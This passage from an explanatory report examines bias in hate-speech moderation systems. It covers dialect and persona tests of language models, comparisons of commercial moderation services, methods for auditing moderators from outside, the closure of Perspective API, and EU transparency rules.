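Earlier experiments with AAE tweets support the first step, and Deas and colleagues' results support the second and third. Törnberg's results fit the fourth, but they don't show that filtering caused them. The pretraining data for most of the 19 models is secret, and bias could also come from hostile uses of the dialect that the filters left in, or from later training. Haq and Saldías cite work by Mire and colleagues on reward models, which score a language model's answers during this later training. The reward models were about 4% less accurate on AAE texts and often scored standard English higher.

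The loop doesn't necessarily get worse each time. A new collection usually starts from a fresh copy of the web, so earlier removals carry over only if its makers reuse an old collection such as C4. Otherwise, the loss grows only if each new filter is more biased than the last. Researchers could test the link between the third and fourth steps by pretraining two small models, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, giving both the same further training, and comparing their false positive rates on AAE posts.

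### Can a model label posts as somebody else?

Some researchers use persona prompts, which tell a model to answer as a particular kind of person. If this worked, a dataset maker could get a range of views without recruiting a diverse group of annotators.

In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) tested 17 models on 5,000 Bangla comments, half of them hateful. The models included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini, o1, and versions of Gemini 1.5 and 2.0, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek R1. The researchers kept the comment, labels and instructions the same, changed only the annotator's identity (for example, from "Female" to "Not Female"), and measured the mismatch rate, which is the share of comments whose label changed.

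Qwen 2.5 changed only 0.86% of its labels between "Female" and "Not Female", while GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 31.45% between "Journalist" and "Not Journalist". Hasan and colleagues conclude that some small models are more reliable than larger ones. But a model that labelled every comment "Not Hateful" would have a mismatch rate of zero, because its labels would never change, and would still mislabel about half the comments. Qwen 2.5's F1 was only a little above 41% in one of the categories where it was most consistent.

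Das, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test in English with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 in *Investigating Annotator Bias in Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection*. Mismatch rates, the share of texts a model labelled differently under two contrasting identities, ranged from 1.7% to 12.4%. GPT-4o gave different labels to 8.5% of 3,003 tweets when prompted to label them as a Muslim and as a non-Muslim. Its accuracy was 69.5% as a Muslim and 67.8% as a non-Muslim.

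There were only two labels, so whenever the two personas disagreed, exactly one of them matched the human label. On about 5.1% of all tweets, the Muslim persona must have been right and the other wrong, with the reverse on 3.4%. Changing the identity changed many labels without making them much more accurate. Running the same prompt twice would show how many labels change even when the identity stays the same.

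Hasan and colleagues count any change as bias. Someone who wants to simulate different people would expect changes, but those changes should match the people's real differences. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they do, using about 136,000 labels that 8,472 people had given to social media posts. For each label, the researchers gave a model called Solar the person's demographic profile and asked it to label the same post.

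They then examined 1,950 combinations of an annotator's trait and a target's trait, such as Christians labelling attacks on bisexual people. For each, they compared annotators who had the trait with those who didn't:

intensity = (times the group gave the more hateful label − times it gave the less hateful one) / all disagreements

If a group gave the more hateful label 120 times and the less hateful one 40 times, the intensity would be (120 − 40) / (120 + 40) = 0.5. A score of 0 means the group gave both labels equally often.

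People's labels differed significantly in 900 of the combinations (46%), but Solar's differed significantly in only 65 (3.3%). The human figure may be too high, because the significance test treats each person's 17 or so labels as independent. In the 36 combinations where both sets of labels differed significantly, the correlation between human and model intensity was −0.11 (95% interval roughly −0.42 to 0.23). Llama 3, Phi 3 and Starling gave similar results.

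Solar's small differences between personas don't show that it is unbiased, since it may have applied one standard whatever identity the prompt named. A platform therefore can't build a jury of personas and assume that the verdict reflects the groups they represent. Adding detail to the personas may not help either. *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, a 2026 paper on persona prompts, reports cases in which adding attributes reduced agreement with people.

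Political personas also seem to have a limited effect. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that they could greatly change a model's answers to a political questionnaire, but the largest source of variation in its hate speech scores was uncertainty about borderline posts. The personas still had statistically significant effects on those scores, and because the analysis pooled ten target groups, opposite effects on different groups could have cancelled out.

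### Different models, different moderators

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. Four were general language models, two were moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and one was Perspective. Most of the sentences combined a group with a hateful phrase, and some added a call to action. These are the average scores for the same hateful sentences about two of the groups:

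| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Perspective | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.42 | 0.81 |

Scores are safer to compare along a row than down a column, because the systems use different scales. OpenAI's service flagged sentences above about 0.40 and Mistral's above about 0.63. OpenAI's service scored attacks on Christians 0.39 higher than the same attacks on "woke people", while the gap for Mistral's was 0.03. Whether such a gap counts as bias depends on the definition, since many policies protect religious groups but not political ones.

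The systems also disagreed about positive sentences. For statements such as "All [slur] are great people" that used slurs against Black people, Claude gave scores between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's service gave scores between 0.02 and 0.14. For positive sentences about white nationalists, Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 and OpenAI's gave 0.02.

Fasching and Lelkes left a definition of hate speech out of their prompts to see what standards the models would apply by default. The test therefore shows that choosing a model without stating a policy means adopting that model's standards. It doesn't show how much the general models would still disagree if given the same detailed rules.

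### Does a written policy solve the problem?

Language models have advantages as moderators. They can use more context than a word-based classifier, and a platform can change its rules without collecting new labels. Wang and Song found in September 2026 that the newest models can also tell most of HateCheck's attacks from harmless sentences that use the same words. If a policy allows users to quote a slur to condemn it, a model that follows the policy should not flag such posts.

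Models don't always follow the definitions they are given. Chance and Chang gave systems either a bare description of the task or one that also defined reclaimed and derogatory uses of slurs. The definitions changed how the models justified their decisions more than the decisions themselves. Systems with a fixed built-in policy couldn't be steered at all. The models were GPT-4o and small open models from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may respond better. The main dialect and persona tests used models available by early 2026, so they can't show whether the latest ones have the same biases.

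A convincing explanation is weak evidence that a label is right. Most of the models that Hasan and colleagues tested gave reasons that closely resembled people's, even when the models chose the wrong label. The researchers admit that their similarity measures tend to give high scores, but the result is still a reason for auditors not to judge a moderator by its explanations.

More specific rules may help. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, kept the official policy and the model unchanged and added a short "playbook" learned from 240 to 480 labelled examples. The moderating model checks exceptions, such as harmless quotations, before it checks the rules for violations. Each rule also states when it doesn't apply, because a rule that corrects some mistakes can create others:

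change in accuracy = (errors fixed − correct labels broken) / all posts

If a new exception corrects 40 wrong labels in a set of 500 posts but makes 15 correct labels wrong, accuracy rises by 5 percentage points. On two datasets of offensive posts and one of contract terms, the playbooks raised F1 by 4.2 to 11.1 points and cut false positive rates for particular subgroups by up to 24.1 points.

The 24.1-point figure is the best case, not the average. The method also learns from the dataset's labels, so if annotators mistook AAE for abuse, the playbook could contain a written rule that repeats their mistake. But people could read that rule and delete it.

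The wording of a prompt can matter as much as its content. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested small open models on three safety benchmarks, none of them specific to hate speech. On one, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 97% of harmless items with the original prompt and 49% after a paraphrase. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" cut the rate to 33%. On another benchmark, the same swap lowered Gemma-2-9B's false alarm rate from 26% to 4% but raised its miss rate from 6% to 46%. Qwen2.5-7B was steadier, so an auditor has to measure sensitivity to prompt changes for each model.

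### An audit for a language model

The auditor first runs the same posts several times, keeping the model version, settings and full prompt the same, to get a baseline for how often labels change by chance. The auditor then tries several paraphrases of the policy that people agree mean the same thing, with the answer options in different orders.

The auditor can test for dialect bias with the same kind of matched AAE and standard English posts used for an ordinary classifier. Adding a third version in informal standard English helps separate the effect of dialect from the effect of informality. The auditor should send each version in a separate request, because *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that showing them together increases the bias.

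Here are invented results for 1,000 harmless posts, starting from their standard English versions:

| Change | Harmless to hateful | Hateful to harmless | Net change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (same prompt again) | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Paraphrased policy | 40 | 20 | +2 |
| Informal standard English | 30 | 20 | +1 |
| AAE | 80 | 20 | +6 |

If b posts change in one direction and c in the other, the net change is (b − c) / n, and its standard error is:

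√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

For AAE, the net change is 6 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.9 points. Informality accounts for perhaps 1 of the 6 points. The auditor should repeat the dialect test with every paraphrase of the policy. If the gap is 6 points with one wording and 1 point with another, the platform may be able to reduce it by using the second wording, but should confirm this on new posts.

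An audit needs a separate test of whether stating the author's identity changes the model's label. The auditor adds a neutral line about the author, such as "The author is Black", and compares the results with those for other groups and for an equally long line about something irrelevant. A changed label isn't always an error, because knowing the author's group can help to identify a reclaimed slur. The auditor should therefore analyse posts with such slurs separately.

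An auditor can test whether the model follows the written policy by changing the policy and seeing whether the model's decisions change. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) uses one prompt that allows slurs without dehumanising intent and another that removes all slurs, whatever the intent. A friendly post with a reclaimed slur should stay up under the first policy and come down under the second. If the model removes it under both, rewriting the policy may not be enough to correct this.

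Finally, the auditor compares the model's labels with those of several groups of people, because a model that shared one group's mistakes would look accurate when judged by that group's labels. A single small panel can't reveal such mistakes. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), which compares human and model labels for TikTok comments about immigrants, relied on six annotators living in Germany, five of them white and one Asian. The study warns that annotators' politics may affect how they read such comments. If the model's labels will train a smaller classifier, the auditor should also train one version of it on the model's labels and one on each group's labels, then compare their errors on new posts. The smaller classifier could learn the model's bias and keep it after the platform stops using the model.

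## What can outsiders find out about a system in use?

Many of the audits described so far require retraining a classifier, reading its training posts or having them relabelled. Outsiders can rarely do any of these with a commercial system, but they can usually send it text and read the result, which researchers call black-box access.

### What each level of access allows

Suppose an auditor finds that a commercial classifier flags 12% of harmless posts that mention Muslims and 3% of other harmless posts. The auditor can use outputs alone to check whether the gap holds on new posts, and can swap identity terms to see whether the word "Muslim" makes a flag more likely. If the service returns scores as well as decisions, the auditor can also check whether a different threshold would narrow the gap. But the auditor can't identify the cause from outputs alone, because the same outputs could result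 from collecting training posts by searching for slurs, from mistaken labels, or from a shortcut the model learned.

Suppose the company shares its training posts and their final labels. Of 1,000 posts that mention Muslims, 700 are labelled hateful, although only 5% of randomly chosen posts that mention Muslims on the platform are hateful. The way the company searched for posts is a likely cause, but the labels may be wrong too. The auditor asks people who know the community to relabel a random 200 of the 1,000 posts. They judge 35 of the 140 "hateful" posts harmless and leave the other labels unchanged. The hateful share falls from 70% to about 53%, still far above 5%, so both collection and labelling probably contributed.

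The auditor can't tell from the final labels how those 35 mistakes came about. With each annotator's labels, the auditor might find that one of three annotators dissented on 20 of the posts and that all three agreed on the other 15. Another voting rule could have changed the first 20 labels but not the other 15. The 15 unanimous mistakes suggest unclear guidelines or a bias that the annotators shared.

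| Access | What the auditor can do | Stage this can implicate |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Compare errors between groups, swap identity terms, mask words | None with confidence, though scores can show whether the threshold contributes |
| Training posts and final labels as well | Count words, topics and authors, have posts relabelled, train substitute models | Collection, and labelling as a whole |
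| Individual labels as well | Compare annotators, see who was outvoted, try other voting rules | The choice of annotators and the voting rule |

The learning stage is harder to examine from outside. An auditor with the training data can train several substitute models on it. If none of them has the gap, the company's own model or training method is the likely cause. To confirm this, the auditor would need access to that model or the code that trained it.

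### Five commercial services

In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five moderation services, using only black-box access. They used four English datasets, including Civil Comments and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), which focuses on stereotypes and implicit hate. The error rates on these two datasets, in per cent, were:

| Service | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: abuse missed | SBIC: harmless flagged | SBIC: abuse missed |
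|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5 | 8.1 | 12.9 | 25.1 |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4 | 1.8 | 50.3 | 22.4 |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4 | 28.1 | 32.0 | 42.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 53.4 |
| Perspective | 3.3 | 20.9 | 21.8 | 55.0 |

All five services missed more abuse on SBIC. Perspective's good results on Civil Comments are weaker evidence of its accuracy than they seem, because its maker, Jigsaw, also published that dataset.

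Some of the errors depended on the threshold. On ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly machine-written sentences, many of them implicitly hateful, Perspective missed 75.4% of hateful sentences and flagged only 1.2% of harmless ones. But its ROC AUC was 0.83, which suggests the threshold was too high for these sentences.

The services also treated target groups differently. Google's flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, and since 200 of the 400 were harmless, at least 185 of those flags were wrong. Overall, the services were especially likely to flag harmless posts about Black and LGBTQIA+ people. Most services often missed hate against disabled people, and Microsoft's in particular tended to miss attacks on Asian and Latino people.

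The team then swapped identity terms in tens of thousands of sentences. In every service and sample, terms for LGBTQIA+ people got higher average scores than terms for the corresponding majority. The average difference was 0.05 for LGBTQIA+ people as a whole and 0.24 for gay people. Terms for Latino people usually scored slightly lower than terms for white people, which fits the missed attacks.

The error rates of Google's service suggested a strong bias against Muslims, but swapping the identity terms did not. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that related words such as "Islam" caused the false positives. Outsiders could test that with more swaps, but they would need the training data to find out how the model learned to react to those words.

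Two of the researchers also read 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives from ToxiGen and HateXplain. Neutral or descriptive statements about a group made up about a fifth of Perspective's false positives and half of Google's, with the other services in between. Other false positives were reclaimed slurs or replies that condemned hate speech. But the two researchers thought that 13% of Perspective's false positives were hateful, and that 7% to 12% of false negatives, depending on the service, were harmless, so some of the apparent errors were mistakes in the test labels.

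Hartmann and colleagues repeated the error and swap tests about three months later and got consistent results. But the figures describe the services as they were in 2024, and a provider can change its model at any time.

### The rise and closure of Perspective API

Perspective API is the best example of what outsiders can and can't learn about a system. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 after working with Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia. For each text, Perspective returns scores between 0 and 1 for toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats. It was free, eventually covered 18 languages, and processed 500 million requests a day at its peak, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). Its users included the *New York Times* and Vox Media.

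In one of the best-known outside audits, *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) used Perspective to score tweets by prominent American drag queens and by white nationalists. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts had higher toxicity levels than the white nationalists' accounts. LGBTQ people sometimes exchange mock insults to help them cope with hostility, and Perspective didn't identify these as friendly.

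The comparison of accounts doesn't measure an error rate, because Jigsaw defines toxicity largely by rudeness, and a white nationalist can argue politely for racist ideas. Dias Oliva and colleagues found better evidence of bias by reading the tweets, where conventionally offensive words had other meanings in LGBTQ speech. The ranking still shows what could go wrong if a site used toxicity scores to find hate speech.

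Context was still a problem in 2026, when *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* compared Perspective's identity attack scores with the judgements of community members. Some of the largest gaps involved posts that quoted or reclaimed a slur. Another involved a homophobic slur that is also British slang for a cigarette.

Researchers came to rely on Perspective as a measuring instrument. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues surveyed in 2026, 18 were critiques and 83 evaluated Perspective as a classifier. The other 140 used it to measure toxicity in online discussions, filter pretraining data or evaluate language models. Any bias in its scores could therefore affect those papers' findings.

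Perspective also changed without clear notice. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) examined RealToxicityPrompts, a set of texts for testing language models. Perspective had scored the texts before September 2020. When the researchers resubmitted them in February 2023, the number rated toxic fell from about 22,000 to 11,000. The new scores changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark.

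Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users a way to keep the old version. Updates make sense because slurs and coded language change, but a researcher comparing two years of posts using scores collected at different times could mistake an update for a change in behaviour. An outside auditor can guard against this by regularly resubmitting a fixed set of posts and recording the dates.

Outsiders could measure Perspective's biases but not trace them to their sources. *Toxic Bias* (2023) found that Perspective rated German text as more toxic, which could distort comparisons between countries. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Dixon's team at Jigsaw could explain the high scores for "gay" because they had the training comments. Outsiders who found that Perspective over-flagged African American English couldn't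 tell whether the bias came from the posts, the annotators or the instructions.

Jigsaw published more about its system than most providers, enough to show that its annotation scheme was looser than its public definition of a toxic comment. The definition requires a comment to be rude or unreasonable and also likely to drive people away, but the scheme accepted either condition alone. This is evidence of a problem at the labelling stage, but outsiders can't work out how much it contributed to the gaps between groups without details of the annotators and their labels.

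Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Jigsaw is not offering direct help with moving to another service.

To preserve some of the evidence, Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The release contains identifiers instead of the texts, so researchers must get the texts from the original datasets. They can then compare scores between groups or check the scores against new human labels. After the closure, nobody will be able to score new sentences, including new identity swaps, unless Jigsaw releases the model. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and annotation guidelines.

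Some replacements have similar limits. Detoxify is open, but its makers trained it on data from Jigsaw's competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the model behind its "latest" label can change. Researchers can keep a fixed copy of an open guard model such as Llama Guard, but they also need to record the prompt that defines its policy.

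Published studies often provide little help in choosing a fair replacement. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review by Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy of 56 peer-reviewed studies from 2017 to 2025. Only 20 of the studies (35.7%) fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias, while 44.6% reported computing costs. Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely as earlier ones to report fairness tests.

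### What European law makes platforms disclose

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires platforms, apart from most small companies, to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must break these indicators down by official EU language. Outsiders could learn from this breakdown that a system works worse in Hungarian than in German, but not that it wrongly removes more posts about Muslims than about Christians.

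Accuracy alone is also a poor measure. If 0.7% of posts are hateful, a system that never flags anything is 99.3% accurate. Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, calls the accuracy information published so far "essentially meaningless". Davy, a former data scientist on the trust and safety team at the design company Canva, wants platforms to report precision, recall and prevalence instead. Companies already use such measures internally but rarely include them in transparency reports.

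Davy illustrates the problem using Meta's figures on nudity, which the company publishes in more detail than the law's basic categories require. In late 2024, enforcement actions roughly doubled from one quarter to the next, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Meta had apparently removed more harmless posts, but outsiders can't tell from the figures what share of its removals were wrong, because many people never appeal.

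Appeals could be even more misleading in an audit of bias. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 200 posts by group A and 100 by group B. If A appeals 10% of these removals and B appeals 40%, and every appeal succeeds, the platform will restore 20 posts by A and 40 by B. An auditor who counted only restored posts would think the platform had made twice as many mistakes against B as against A, when it had made half as many. Auditors also can't use authors' appeals to learn about hateful posts that the platform never removed.

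The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations* required platforms to start collecting data in a standard form on 1 July 2025, with the first reports due in early 2026. According to the Commission, researchers can now easily compare how many moderation decisions different platforms make in a given area. These counts don't show how many of the decisions were right.

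*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checks the first standardised transparency reports from eight large platforms, including Facebook, TikTok, X and YouTube, against a public EU database in which platforms must record each moderation decision and the reasons for it. The eight platforms submitted 630 million records for the second half of 2025. Every platform had problems with the format, timeliness, consistency or completeness of its data. The median delay in submitting a record was 30.9 days for X and 17.6 days for TikTok.

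Even perfect records would not be enough to audit for bias, because they describe each decision but don't contain the post or link to it. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the decision was right or which group the post was about. Posts that the platform left alone don't appear. It can be unclear which decisions were automated. Trujillo and colleagues cite earlier work in which X, Facebook and Instagram reported extensive use of fully automated moderation, but their records in the database described the decisions as not fully automated.

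Article 40 of the Act, which lets vetted researchers request data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks, may prove more useful. Davy notes that the request process is now running but that it will take time to see what researchers can learn from it. The article doesn't cover every system. According to Hartmann's 2025 audit, Jigsaw fell outside the rule even though Google was covered.

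To measure bias, researchers could request a random sample of posts, both removed and left up, with the classifier's score and the platform's decision for each. They could then have people label the posts independently. To trace the cause of any bias they found, they would also need to request the training posts, the labeling guidelines and each annotator's labels.
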